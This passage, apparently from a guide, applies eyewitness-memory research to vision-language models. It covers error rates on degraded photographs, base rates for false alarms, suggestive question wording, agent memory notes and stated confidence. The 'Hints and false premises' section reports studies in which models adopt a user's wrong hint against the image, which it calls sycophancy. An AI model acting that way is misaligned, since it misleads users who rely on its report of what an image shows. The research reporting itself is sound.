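Many users won't run such a test, but they can use an error rate from published tests of other models. This works better than the human case might suggest. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) gave 12,855 questions, sorted by kind of task, such as counting objects or reading text, to 27 open models and six proprietary ones, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Among the open models, the kind of task accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy and the model's overall level for another 36%, which left only 20% for strengths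 and weaknesses specific to each model.

Asking the model what it is bad at works much worse. Before seeing any test questions, the models predicted their own accuracy on each kind of question. The open models' predictions identified the harder of two kinds in 52% of cases, barely better than chance, while the average accuracy of the other models identified it in 94%. Most open models also predicted that they would count 21 to 50 objects about as accurately as one to three, and every one of them lost more accuracy on the larger counts than it had predicted.

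An error rate borrowed from other models doesn't hold for a model that has improved on its predecessors. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash counted large numbers of objects far better than the other models' results would suggest. A rate for a kind of task is also an average, so it doesn't show whether the model is more likely to err on one photograph than on another of the same kind. The insurer should therefore test the model on photographs of dim car parks rather than look up a score for "attribute recognition".

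### Photographs by people who cannot check them

Blind people who photograph a tin to find out what is in it depend entirely on the model's report, and often can't tell whether the photograph is any good. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who used AI to describe images. About three-quarters used it at least weekly to identify products. Many found taking a good photograph the hardest part, and the most common error they encountered was missing information, such as the brand or the ingredients.

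The researchers then assembled 1,859 photographs of products that blind and low-vision people had taken in daily life. They recorded which ones were blurred, badly framed or rotated, and asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B to identify the products. The best model was right 98% of the time on photographs without these flaws. GPT-4.1 did best on flawed photographs, with 75% accuracy, which fell to 69% when a photograph had several flaws.

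Those figures correspond to error rates of 2%, 25% and 31%. A user who relied on the 2% figure for a blurred photograph would expect less than a tenth of the errors that actually occur. Panels of nutritional text and rounded labels on cans also lowered accuracy. None of the four models got everything right in the study's sample of difficult photographs, although sighted people could recognise the products, so the photographs contained enough information for a person to identify them.

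These models date from 2024 and 2025. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) suggests that blur remained a problem for at least one newer model. Strong blur cut Gemini 3 Flash's success rate at working with household devices from 55% to 39%, while covering 40% of the image with black patches lowered it only to 47%. This task differs from naming products, so we can't tell from the two sets of figures whether models are getting better at handling blur. Kim and Moon tested several of the newer models of 2026 on degraded images, but not on photographs like those in Garg and colleagues' study.

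### Where the human list of bad conditions misleads

Blur and distance lead both people and models to make more errors because less detail reaches them. Other factors that affect eyewitnesses transfer less easily to models. Fear has no obvious counterpart in a model. Viewing time is irrelevant for a still photograph, although a model that receives one frame per second of a video can miss something that happens between frames. The cross-race effect might have a counterpart, because many researchers attribute it to people having more practice with some faces than others, and a model's training images may be just as uneven. That is a reason to test the model in use for the effect, and the size of the effect in people can't be used to predict the result.

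More seriously, models have failed under conditions that would raise no concerns by eyewitness standards. In *Caption This, Reason That*, Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025) used clear pictures of everyday objects, each in one of four corners. When a task identified the relevant object by its position, GPT-4o was right 76% of the time and people were right 99% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy was much closer to people's when it only had to remember what kind of object it had seen.

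Counting, spatial relations and small text were the usual examples of such failures. By November 2026 they no longer formed a single group. For one typical open model, Kim and Moon list the average accuracy of the other open models on each kind of task:

| Kind of task | Average accuracy of open models (%) |
|---|---|
| Spatial relations, such as left of or above | 86 |
| Recognising text | 72 |
| Counting objects | 71 |
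| Finding a small detail in a large image | 66 |

Spatial relations had become one of the easier kinds of question, though the sample questions offer only two answers, so guessing would get about half of them right. Questions about small details were still hard for open models, but GPT-6.1 Terra answered 94% of them correctly. The old list of weaknesses is therefore a poor guide to the best proprietary models, but there is still reason to doubt an open model's counting and its reading of small text. Kim and Moon did not test people on the same questions, so we can't tell from their results which models have caught up with human observers.

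Current AI models have some weaknesses that an eyewitness researcher would not think to test for. In *Seeing vs. Counting*, Liu (2026) asked Gemini models to copy out the connections in drawings of large grids. From a single upright view, Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 2.8% of the horizontal lines but only 0.8% of the vertical ones. A second reading of the same view tended to miss the same lines. When the second reading used a rotated copy instead, and close-ups were used to settle disagreements, the system read 86 of 96 grids perfectly, compared with 57 when both readings were upright and the same close-ups were used.

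Liu also found that a model can see a drawing correctly and still miscount. On smaller drawings, the model had to count things such as the routes from one corner to another. In 115 of the 144 wrong answers, Gemini 3.8 Flash had copied the drawing perfectly and then miscounted, so a sharper image would not have helped.

Models are also weak at judging what a person could do in a place. *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text* (Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions of 40 scenes by 18 models with those of more than 2,000 people. The models' answers were close to people's when naming the scene and its objects, but much less so when saying where someone could sit or how a blind person should walk through, and newer models did no better. The study measured resemblance to human answers, so a sensible but unusual answer could have scored badly. The newest models tested,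 such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

### What can spoil a measured rate

An error rate applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Newer versions are often better, but GPT-5.2 invented readings of missing charts more often than GPT-5.1 did, so a user can't treat an older version's rate as an upper limit. Settings matter too. Kim and Moon turned the proprietary models' reasoning off or down to its lowest level, and a user who leaves it on may get different results.

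Image size is an especially easy setting to overlook. In Kim and Moon's tests, images were shrunk if they exceeded 16.9 megapixels for GPT-6.1 Terra or 1.2 megapixels for Claude Haiku 5.5. Shrinking a 12-megapixel photograph to 1.2 megapixels divides each side by about 3.2. A number plate 120 pixels wide is reduced to 38, much as if the photographer had stood three times as far away. Two services could run the same model on the same file and have quite different error rates just because they resize the image differently.

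Test images can also be easier than the image in a real case, because people tend to ask about pictures they can't make out themselves, while benchmark makers tend to prefer pictures with a clear right answer. Damage to an image can hide objects, but it can also make a model report objects that aren't there. *SpaceDG* (2026) examined the errors of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on degraded images and found that blur and compression had created false patterns, which misled the model's counts. A test that records only the objects a model misses would leave out the ones it wrongly adds.

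Finally, a benchmark may reward answers that depend little on the image. Removing the images, as in the earlier comparison, reveals some of these answers, and blurring the images reveals more. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blurred images in steps and tracked the answers of three small open models. On a benchmark that asks whether a given object is present, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the heaviest blur, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But many answers never changed as the blur increased, and 93.3% of those were correct. They count as much towards the benchmark score as answers that depended on a careful look. A user whose case depends on a small detail should leave out of the test any questions whose answers stay the same when the image is blurred.

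### When the thing reported is rare

Users can't judge how far to trust a particular alarm from an error rate alone, even if the rate is accurate and well matched. In October 2025 an AI system that scans security cameras for weapons raised an alert about a student outside a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. The system had mistaken a crisp packet for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. BBC News reported that human reviewers had already looked at the alert and found no threat, but that the principal missed this and contacted the school's safety team, which called the police.

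A single false alarm doesn't show how accurate a system is, because even an accurate system can produce many of them. Suppose a system examines 10,000 clips, of which 10 show a weapon. It reports 95% of the weapons, but it also wrongly reports a weapon in 2% of the other clips, which is about 200 false alarms.

| | Weapon | No weapon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Expected alerts | 9.5 | 199.8 | 209.3 |

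Fewer than 10 of about 209 alerts are right, or 4.5%. An alert is still strong evidence, because its likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.02 = 47.5 raises the probability of a weapon from 0.1% to 4.5%. That amply justifies having someone look at the footage at once, but it is a very weak reason to point a gun at anybody.

The base rate is much higher in police lineups. Wixted and Mickes estimate from Houston police data that 35% of lineups contained a guilty suspect. At that rate, evidence with the same likelihood ratio of 47.5 would be right about 96% of the time. A jury's experience with good witnesses, or a user's experience with a model on everyday photographs, may be a sound guide to common events but badly misleading about rare ones.

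For half of the alerts to be right, the system in the example would have to cut its false reports from 2% of harmless clips to just under 0.1%, or about one in 1,050. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this rate would take more than 3,000 harmless clips with no false alerts. Those clips would also have to show what people carry outside schools, including phones, umbrellas and crisp packets, because a system tested only on empty corridors could pass with no false alerts and still raise one when a student walks past eating crisps. Developers can use the same sort of material in training. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a weapon detector that was trained partly on pictures of harmless hand-held objects and penalised each time it reported a weapon in one.

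## Asking questions that do not suggest the answer

A measured error rate applies only to the question used to measure it. Suppose the insurer with the dim car park tested a model by asking "Does this car have a dented door?", and an employee later asks it "How bad is the dent?" The measured rate no longer applies, because the new question assumes there is a dent. This makes it a suggestive question, one whose wording or context favours one answer. Wording is a system variable, and a fact-finder can easily change it.

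### Cars that hit and cars that smashed

In the best-known experiment on wording, Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven films of traffic accidents, each between 5 and 30 seconds long. After each film, the students wrote an account of the accident and then answered specific questions, including one about the cars' speed. Nine students read a version that asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, and four other groups of nine each read a version with a different verb.

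| Verb in the question | Average estimate (mph) |
|---|---|
| Contacted | 31.8 |
| Hit | 34.0 |
| Bumped | 38.1 |
| Collided | 39.3 |
| Smashed | 40.8 |

The true speed influenced the students' estimates much less than the verb did. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds. The average estimate was 37.7 mph for a crash at 20 mph, 36.2 for one at 30, and 39.7 and 36.1 for two at 40. The students could hardly tell 20 mph from 40, so a single word could change their estimates considerably.

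Loftus and Palmer offered two explanations. The first is that the verb biased only the answer. A student who can't decide between 30 and 40 mph picks the speed that better fits the verb, and the memory stays the same. The second is that the verb changed the memory, so the student remembers the crash as worse than it was. In that case, the student should also remember other things that go with a worse crash, such as broken glass.

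In one experiment, 150 students watched a film with a four-second accident. The researchers then asked fifty of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, asked another fifty the same question with "hit", and asked the other fifty nothing about speed. A week later, without showing the film again, they asked all the students whether they had seen broken glass, though the film showed none. In the "smashed" group 16 said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group not asked about speed.

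Loftus and Palmer found that among students with similar speed estimates, the "smashed" group still reported glass about 12 percentage points more often. Students who guessed a higher speed may have inferred that there was glass, but that would not explain the whole difference. Loftus and Palmer proposed that what a witness saw and what the questioner supplied merge into one memory, so the witness can no longer tell which detail came from where.

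The data don't quite establish that the question changed the students' memories. A student who still remembered being asked about a smash could have reasoned a week later that smashes break glass, which would again be a biased answer. Most of the "smashed" group, 34 of 50, also correctly said they had not seen broken glass.

### Trouble repeating the result

Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, list three studies in which the verb in the question made no difference to speed estimates, and others in which it mattered only under certain conditions, such as an accident in an unfamiliar setting. They noticed that all the published replications had left out a step from the original study, in which students wrote an account of the accident before answering the speed question. They suspected that this omission might explain the failures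 to replicate.

In two experiments, 1,204 people watched a short video of a two-car accident. The verb "smashed" did not produce reliably higher speed estimates than "hit" in the first experiment or "contacted" in the second. In the first experiment, writing an account beforehand made no difference to the verb's effect. People who wrote longer accounts were less likely to show the effect. That may mean that a fuller memory resists suggestion, but the analysis was exploratory, and people who watch closely may simply write more.

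The 1974 averages are therefore a poor guide to how much one verb will change a witness's answer. Holmes and colleagues did not repeat the one-week follow-up question about broken glass, so their results neither support nor weaken that finding.

### Information that arrives after the event

Much more evidence than the verb experiment supports the broader claim that information people encounter after an event can distort their reports of it, which is called the misinformation effect. In the standard design, people watch an event, encounter a false detail about it and then answer questions about the original. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *The history of an idea*, count many hundreds of such studies, in which people have, for example, remembered a stop sign as a yield sign or a green jacket as brown. The false detail can come from a question, from the news or from another witness.

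Misinformation distorts memory more after a long delay, when the original memory has weakened, and when people encounter it more than once. Older studies found that warning people before they encountered misinformation worked, but that warning them afterwards did little. A 2014 meta-analysis found that later warnings cut the effect by nearly half, though results in individual studies ranged from no benefit to eliminating the effect completely. People with exceptionally detailed memories of their own lives accepted false details as readily as anyone else.

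Under the usual rules for interviewing witnesses, the interviewer begins by asking for a free account, in which the witness describes everything in their own words without interruption. Open questions come next, such as "What was the man wearing?" once the witness has mentioned a man. Specific questions come last, because a question like "Was the jacket green or brown?" contains possible answers. The interviewer never supplies a fact that the witness hasn't mentioned.

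Witnesses should give a free account before they answer specific questions, because a question can influence everything they say afterwards. This order doesn't make them immune to suggestion. Loftus and Palmer's students had all written a free account before they were asked how fast the cars were going, and the verb in that question still affected their estimates. But an early account records what the witness said before any suggestion, so anyone can compare it with what the witness says later.

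### The verb experiment on a model

In the blog post *Loftus & Palmer 2.0*, Stehlík (2025) tried the five verbs on GPT-5.1. Each prompt contained a photograph of a car accident and an instruction to make a best guess at the speed in km/h rather than refuse. Stehlík ran the experiment 100 times for each verb.

"Smashed" and "collided" produced slightly higher estimates than "hit" and "contacted", but the differences were smaller than in 1974. "Bumped", which came in the middle for the students, produced the lowest estimates. GPT-4.1, an older model that does not reason at length before answering, gave lower speeds overall. Its estimates followed the expected order a little more closely, with the same dip for "bumped". Stehlík suggests that reasoning may keep a model's answers closer to what the picture shows, but the two models differ in many other ways that could explain the results. Nobody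 seems to have rerun the experiment on newer models.

This is thin evidence because it comes from one photograph and one task. It also isn't clear that the models made a mistake. A still photograph shows little about speed, and a user who writes "smashed" may know something about the crash, so taking the verb into account could be reasonable. But the fact-finder wants to learn what the photograph adds to what they already believe. If the model's estimate is high partly because the user wrote "smashed", a user who treats that estimate as independent support for a fast crash is counting their own opinion twice.

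### What is there and how it looks

A much larger experiment shows that two innocent-looking questions can get opposite answers. For *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) drew 300 new pictures based on 25 well-known illusions, such as two equal lines that look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered questions about the pictures in October 2026, each with extended reasoning on and off. Each of the 460,800 questions began a new conversation.

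When asked about the physical fact ("Which line is actually longer?"), the models gave the illusory answer 0.4% to 13% of the time, depending on the model and setting. When told that the lines were equal and then asked which one looked longer even so, they gave it 71% to 89% of the time. The phrase "even so" invites an answer other than "same", which probably inflates those figures. But some pictures had a reversed version in which the illusion favoured the other side, and in three of the four settings the answers tended to switch sides too, which a habit of answering "top" can't explain.

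Questions about how something looks and how it actually is can have different correct answers. People may still say that one line looks longer than another after measuring both and finding them equal. A fact-finder makes a mistake by asking one question and treating the answer as if it answered the other. "Does this signature look different from that one?" and "Is this signature different from that one?" are nearly interchangeable in conversation, but a user who wants to know whether the signatures are different should ask the second question.

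Watanabe also falsely told the models that one side was slightly larger. On control pictures, which lacked the features that cause the illusion, Sonnet followed the false statement in about 84% of the answers that named a side. On the illusions themselves, most answers that named a side matched the illusion rather than the statement. This suggests that a user's false statement does most harm when the picture gives the model little reason to answer otherwise, much as a verb could change the students' estimates because they had little idea of the speed.

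### Hints and false premises

People who upload a picture often say what they think is in it. Rahman, Anwar and colleagues (2025), in *PENDULUM*, asked five models 2,003 questions about 751 images in three ways: neutrally, with a correct hint and with a wrong hint. For a picture of two camouflaged bananas, the wrong hint was "I see 4 bananas here." The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models. The last column, the swing, is the sum of the two changes from the neutral score.

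| Model | Neutral | Correct hint | Wrong hint | Swing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71 | 82 | 67 | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 52 | 61 | 46 | 15 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 65 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 48 | 69 | 28 | 41 |

The fifth model, GPT-5, rose from 73% to 81% with correct hints. Its scores with wrong hints exactly match its neutral scores in all six kinds of image. This looks like a copying error, because the paper also reports that wrong hints turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 5% of the questions. GPT-5 is still the steadiest of the five on the other measures. The benchmark predates the models released in 2026, which may behave differently.

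Some cases are much more extreme than the averages. On puzzle pictures, such as one that asks for the number of a parking space under a car, Qwen-VL-Max was right 43% of the time with a neutral question, 100% with a correct hint and 3% with a wrong one. If nearly all of its wrong answers repeated the hint, it agreed with users about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The likelihood ratio of its agreement would then be about 1.00 ÷ 0.97, or 1.03, so its agreement would be almost no evidence that the user was right. A model's tendency to adopt what the user asserts or seems to want, against the evidence, is called sycophancy.

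*Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) found a larger effect with longer texts. Persuasive conversations containing misinformation cut the performance of 11 models by an average of 48.2% on questions they had answered correctly without it. The conversations included arguments to persuade the model as well as false information, so the figure reflects both pressure and suggestion.

A question can also suggest an answer through what it assumes. "How fast was the white car going when it ran the stop sign?", from Loftus's later work, implies that there was a stop sign. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an automated examiner to interview models about pictures. Some of its questions rested on false premises, such as "What is the man using to eat the cake?" for a picture with no man in it. The models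 were especially poor at rejecting such premises. Those tested included GPT-4o and small open models, so newer ones may do better. It is safer to ask what the picture shows before asking anything that depends on the answer.

Even a yes/no question that contains no hint can produce less accurate answers than an open one. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly in open form and asked them again as yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V each got at least one of these versions wrong more than 15% of the time on a general set of questions. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of attention on the relevant part of the image fell from 19% with open questions to 12% or 13% with the others. The comparison favours open questions somewhat, because it leaves out every case in which a model got the open question wrong but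 would have got the yes/no version right. Still, the results are a reason to start with an open question, at least with open-weight models of that generation.

### Earlier questions in the same conversation

In one experiment, asking models one question changed their answer to another, even though none of the questions contained a hint. In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (October 2026) showed models a table with numbered blocks and a figure called the director standing on the far side. A partition hid the largest block from the director, who told the model to "move the largest block". The researchers counted the largest block the director could see as the correct choice.

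When this was the only question, five of six GPT models chose the hidden block in at most 7% of replies. All six (GPT-5.5, three versions of GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) chose it 12 to 88 percentage points more often when they were first asked which blocks the director could see, even though they mostly answered that first question correctly. Qwen3.8-27B chose it 17 points more often, while the experiment detected no effect in Grok 4.6 or Muse Glimmer-30B. When the first question was instead how many blocks were on the table, the rate changed by at most 5.4 points in the five GPT models that were asked it.

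The models had read the picture correctly. Guo and colleagues argue that the earlier question about the director's view led them to take "the largest block" to mean the largest in their own view. When the prompt explained that the director neither knew about nor referred to hidden blocks, fewer than 1% of replies reported the director's view correctly but still chose the hidden block. A user could create the same confusion by asking what a driver could see through the windscreen, and then which pedestrian is nearest. It's better to write "nearest to the driver" or "nearest to the camera".

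On three of the GPT models, the effect persisted when the earlier question came in a separate turn of the same conversation. But in an earlier version of the task by other researchers, asking what the director could see raised the average share of correct choices across nine models from 12.0% to 59.3%. A user can't tell in advance whether a seemingly harmless preliminary question will help or hurt.

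*Read Together, Answer Apart* (November 2026) found that answering several questions about the same image together both corrected and caused mistakes in 22 open models. Every model corrected between 15.4% and 29.8% of the mistakes it made when it answered each question alone, apparently because the earlier questions helped it find the right part of the picture. But the models also got wrong some questions they had answered correctly alone, from 4.7% of them in stronger models to 30.8% in weaker ones. Suppose a strong model gets 80 of 100 questions right when it answers them separately. If answering them together corrects a fifth of its 20 mistakes and makes 5% of its 80 correct answers wrong, it gains four answers and loses four, so its score stays the same even though eight answers have changed.

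### What a fresh session removes

The wording of a question can shift what both people and models report, but it can alter memory only in people. Loftus and Palmer proposed that a suggestive question might bias the answer or change the memory itself. Only the first explanation has a counterpart in a model that still has access to the image, because the question changes the text in the model's context but not the visual tokens. Ordinary use doesn't retrain the model, so the suggestion is gone in a new conversation that carries nothing over from the last one.

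The rule to ask open questions and the rule against supplying facts carry over directly from eyewitness interviews to AI systems. The order of questions matters much less, because the user can ask for the free account, ask the open question and ask the specific question in separate sessions, where none of them can affect the others. In a single session, starting with the free account may even do harm, because Li and colleagues found that unsupported claims made early in a conversation tended to reinforce themselves later. A user who suspects that a preliminary question would help the model find a small detail can test this by asking about the detail with and without it.

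A fresh session clears the model's context, but a user who already believes the door is dented will tend to write the same slanted question every time. In Uriah Courtney's case, the officer who ran the lineup likewise knew which man was the suspect. Someone who doesn't know what is in dispute can write the question instead. The image can also carry a suggestion, either in a caption printed across it or in a file name like "dented-door.jpg" if the software passes that on.

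### Agents that report from notes

Starting a new session doesn't help when an agent has kept only written notes, because a false detail in the notes carries over. This is much closer to the changed memory that Loftus and Palmer described.

*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) includes a test modelled on the misinformation experiments. Six memory systems for AI agents took in a series of conversations in which a less reliable source, such as a rumour or an assistant's mistaken statement, might contradict an established fact. Gemini 3 Flash then answered questions from what each system had stored. It was right between 46% and 86% of the time, depending on the memory system, compared with 91% when it had the full record. The test has only 14 episodes, so small differences between systems mean little.

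The systems that rewrote their memories often lost track of who said what. Across the study, the worst of them supported correct answers to 18% of questions about sources, compared with 66% for the full record.

In *Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, November 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote its notes each night from a record of the day's conversations. Changing details in 40% of the messages to plausible wrong ones cut its later recall from 76% to 60%. Replacing or interrupting the same share of messages with text from *Moby-Dick* made no difference, because the model recognised the intrusion and left it out. It recorded the plausible errors as fact, often even when another message had the correct version. Zou compares this with the misinformation effect, but in the human experiments the errors come after the memory has formed. Here they were in the record before the model wrote its notes.

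Nobody appears to have published a test of how false information introduced later affects an agent's answers from notes about what it has seen. *eMEM* (2026) comes closest. Its agent answered questions about simulated houses from stored observations, in eight tests borrowed from research on human memory, but none of the tests introduced false information after the observations. In one test, half of the yes/no questions named objects that were absent, and the agent wrongly said yes to about 15.5% of those. An agent can therefore give false reports from its notes even when the question isn't misleading.

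In the simple experiment that is missing, an agent would view a series of screens, write its notes and delete the images. A user would then mention a wrong delivery date in passing, and a day later someone else would ask the agent for the date. Until someone runs this experiment, users who depend on an agent's notes should keep the images as well. *MemEye* (2026) also recommends this, but because notes lose fine visual detail. Recording in the notes where each fact came from also helps, because it keeps a date read from a screen separate from one that a user mentioned.

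### A script for one photograph

Suppose the insurer has the original photograph from the car park. Nobody disputes that it shows a silver car, and the question is whether the rear door is dented. The employee's first draft might be "How bad is the dent in the silver car's rear door?" A neutral version needs three questions, each in its own fresh session:

- **Free account:** "Describe everything you can make out in this photograph."
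- **Open question:** "What condition are the silver car's doors in? If the photograph does not show this, say so."
- **Specific question:** "Is the silver car's rear door dented, undamaged or impossible to judge from this photograph?"

If the model mentions a dent in its free account, it has done so without prompting. We can conclude little if it doesn't mention one, because a general description leaves out most of what is in a picture.

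To measure the effect of suggestion, the employee adds one sentence before the specific question. In half of the runs it is "A colleague thinks the rear door is dented." In the other half, the last word is "undamaged". Everything else stays the same, except that the employee varies the order of the three possible answers, in case the model favours whichever comes first. The specific question on its own serves as the baseline. With 100 fresh sessions for each version, the results might look like this:

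| Sentence before the question | Runs answering "dented" |
|---|---|
| Colleague thinks it is dented | 80 |
| None | 55 |
| Colleague thinks it is undamaged | 30 |

The colleague's opinion moves the answer by 80 − 30 = 50 percentage points. Allowing for chance variation between runs, the true effect is probably between 38 and 62 points. The answer therefore depends heavily on what the user says, so the employee should look for a better photograph or inspect the car. If the counts had been 97 and 95, the wording would hardly have mattered, though the answer could still have been wrong.

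The wording of the question also affects how strongly a reported dent supports the conclusion that the car is dented. Suppose the model, asked the neutral question about the insurer's checked photographs, reports a dent in 90% of the dented cars and 2% of the undamaged ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90 ÷ 0.02 = 45. With the colleague's suspicion in the prompt, the model reports a dent in 95% of the dented cars and 40% of the undamaged ones, so the ratio falls to 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4. The model's answer would read the same in either case, so the insurer should file the exact question with the answer.

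## Recording and interpreting the model's stated confidence

If the insurer's employee adds "How sure are you?" to the question about the rear door, the model will answer with a figure such as 90%. The figure's value to a fact-finder depends on how often the model is right when it gives that figure, even though it seems to apply to this particular photograph. Eyewitness researchers spent decades studying how well people's stated confidence predicts their accuracy, and they changed their conclusion during that time.

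### Two views of the confident witness

Psychologists used to warn courts that a witness's confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Elizabeth Loftus wrote in 1979 that "one should not take high confidence as any absolute guarantee of anything". *If I'm Certain, Is It True?* (Loftus and Greenspan, 2017) quotes this passage as typical of its time. In 2005 the Georgia Supreme Court advised trial judges to stop telling jurors that they could consider a witness's certainty. In 2014 the American Psychological Association told a court that the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was between little more than 0 and 0.29, on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship.

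Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argued that these warnings confused two kinds of confidence. Confidence in the courtroom deserves suspicion, but confidence at the first identification can be highly informative if the police collect it under pristine conditions. This is their name for a first, fair, uncontaminated identification test with confidence recorded at once. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017), in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, list the five requirements:

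- The lineup contains only one suspect.
- The suspect does not stand out.
- The witness hears beforehand that the offender might not be there.
- Neither the witness nor the officer running the lineup knows which person is the suspect.
- The witness states their confidence at the time of the identification.

BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted* describes a survey in which 90% of memory experts agreed that a witness's confidence can be informative when police follow best practice and ask for it immediately.

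### Accuracy at each level of confidence

Part of the change came from choosing a different statistic. A court wants to know how often witnesses who are this confident turn out to be right, so researchers now calculate:

accuracy at a confidence level = guilty suspects identified at that level ÷ all suspects identified at that level

Wixted and Mickes apply this to an online experiment by Ayala and colleagues, in which 6,230 people saw a culprit at a simulated distance of 10 to 210 feet (3 to 64 metres). The table covers those who then saw all six lineup photographs together. About half of the lineups contained the culprit. The others had no designated suspect, so the analysis counts one-sixth of the wrong choices in them as choices of an innocent suspect.

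| Stated confidence (0 to 100) | Culprit chosen | Innocent suspect chosen | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–60 | 262 | 65 | 80 |
| 70–80 | 219 | 20 | 92 |
| 90–100 | 414 | 9 | 98 |

The least confident witnesses were wrong about ten times as often as the most confident. Yet if we number the three confidence levels 1, 2 and 3, the correlation between confidence and accuracy in the same table is only about 0.26, which would have counted as weak in the psychologists' brief. Only 94 of the 989 choices were wrong, which limits how high the correlation can be.

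The 98% excludes witnesses who picked a filler, one of the people in a lineup whom police know to be innocent, because that mistake does no harm to a suspect. Of the 483 people who chose anyone with high confidence, 414 chose the culprit, which is 86%. A model that reports a dent has no equivalent of fillers, so none of its mistakes can be excluded this way. The 86% is therefore the better figure for comparing a confident witness with a confident model.

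Other datasets give similar results. Wixted and Mickes note that accuracy at high confidence often exceeds 95% in studies with pristine lineups. A doctoral thesis from the University of Bristol, *Eyewitness Identifications and Assessments of Them* (2025), reanalysed more than 58,000 identifications from published experiments and found that high-confidence and rapid ones were consistently more than 90% accurate.

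### The Houston lineups

People in experiments know that nobody will go to prison because of their answer. The best evidence on real witnesses comes from 348 photo lineups that the Houston police ran in 2013, according to UC San Diego's *Confidence Counts*. The officers running them didn't know who the suspect was, and they recorded confidence at once as low, medium or high. Wixted and Mickes give the counts:

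| Confidence | Chose the suspect | Chose a filler |
|---|---|---|
| High | 71 | 17 |
| Medium | 28 | 33 |
| Low | 15 | 54 |

Nobody knows for certain which of these suspects were guilty, but the filler choices give an estimate of how many were innocent. In a fair lineup of six, witnesses should pick an innocent suspect about as often as any one of the five fillers. The 17 confident filler choices therefore imply at most three or four confident choices of an innocent suspect, so about 95% of the 71 confident suspect choices were correct. By the same reasoning, as many as 11 of the 15 suspects chosen with low confidence could have been innocent.

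Wixted and Mickes fitted a statistical model to the same counts and estimated that about 97% of high-confidence choices would be correct if half of the lineups contained a guilty suspect. If 35% of lineups did, as they estimate, the figure would be about 95%, which agrees with the rough calculation.

Both methods assume that the lineups were fair. Critics suspected that innocent suspects matched the witness's description better than the fillers did, but 48 mock witnesses who had only the descriptions picked the suspects no more often than chance. Mock witnesses can't reveal every bias. For example, if the real witness had already seen an innocent suspect's photograph on social media, that face would attract more choices than a filler's. Wixted and Mickes refitted their model to allow for such a bias and found no sign of it, but the test probably can't exclude a small one because there were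 so few filler choices at high confidence.

### Why a witness's confidence can track accuracy

The standard explanation is that a witness's choice and confidence both depend on a memory signal, which is stronger when a face better matches what the witness remembers. The witness chooses someone only if the strongest signal in the lineup passes a threshold called the decision criterion. To report medium confidence, the witness needs that signal to pass a higher threshold, and to report high confidence, a higher one still.

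In the model fitted to the Houston lineups that showed all the photographs together, the average signal from a culprit is 2.93 standard deviations above the average from an innocent person. The three thresholds are at 1.27, 1.73 and 2.28. From a normal curve we can work out what each level of confidence is worth:

- **High confidence:** the signal passes the top threshold for about 74% of culprits and 1.1% of innocent people, a likelihood ratio of about 66.
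- **Medium confidence:** the signal falls between the upper two thresholds for 14% of culprits and 3.1% of innocent people, a ratio of about 4.7.
- **Low confidence:** it falls between the lower two for 6.7% of culprits and 6.0% of innocent people, a ratio of about 1.1.

These figures treat each face separately, but including the competition from the other five barely changes them. On this model, a hesitant choice, like the victim's first choice of Uriah Courtney, is almost no evidence.

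Confidence can stay informative in poor conditions only if witnesses lower it to allow for how badly they saw. Participants in Ayala and colleagues' experiment mostly did this. At 10 feet, 33% of them identified a suspect with high confidence, compared with less than 3% at 210 feet. The few who were still highly confident at 210 feet were right 89% of the time.

The experiment by Lockamyeir and colleagues was less comforting. At 20 metres, only 19 of 1,194 people identified a suspect with high confidence, and their accuracy was 63%. Wixted and Mickes reply that a handful of careless participants could have produced that figure, and that such identifications are rare. The first point is fair, but the second is less reassuring to a jury that is hearing from a confident witness who stood 20 metres away, because that jury already has one of the rare cases.

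### How approval inflates confidence

In 1985 a jury convicted Ronald Cotton of rape, largely because Jennifer Thompson confidently identified him in court. Wixted and Wells recount that when she first saw his photograph, she hesitated for nearly five minutes before saying, "I think this is the guy." The police then confirmed her choice, and she became increasingly sure. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him.

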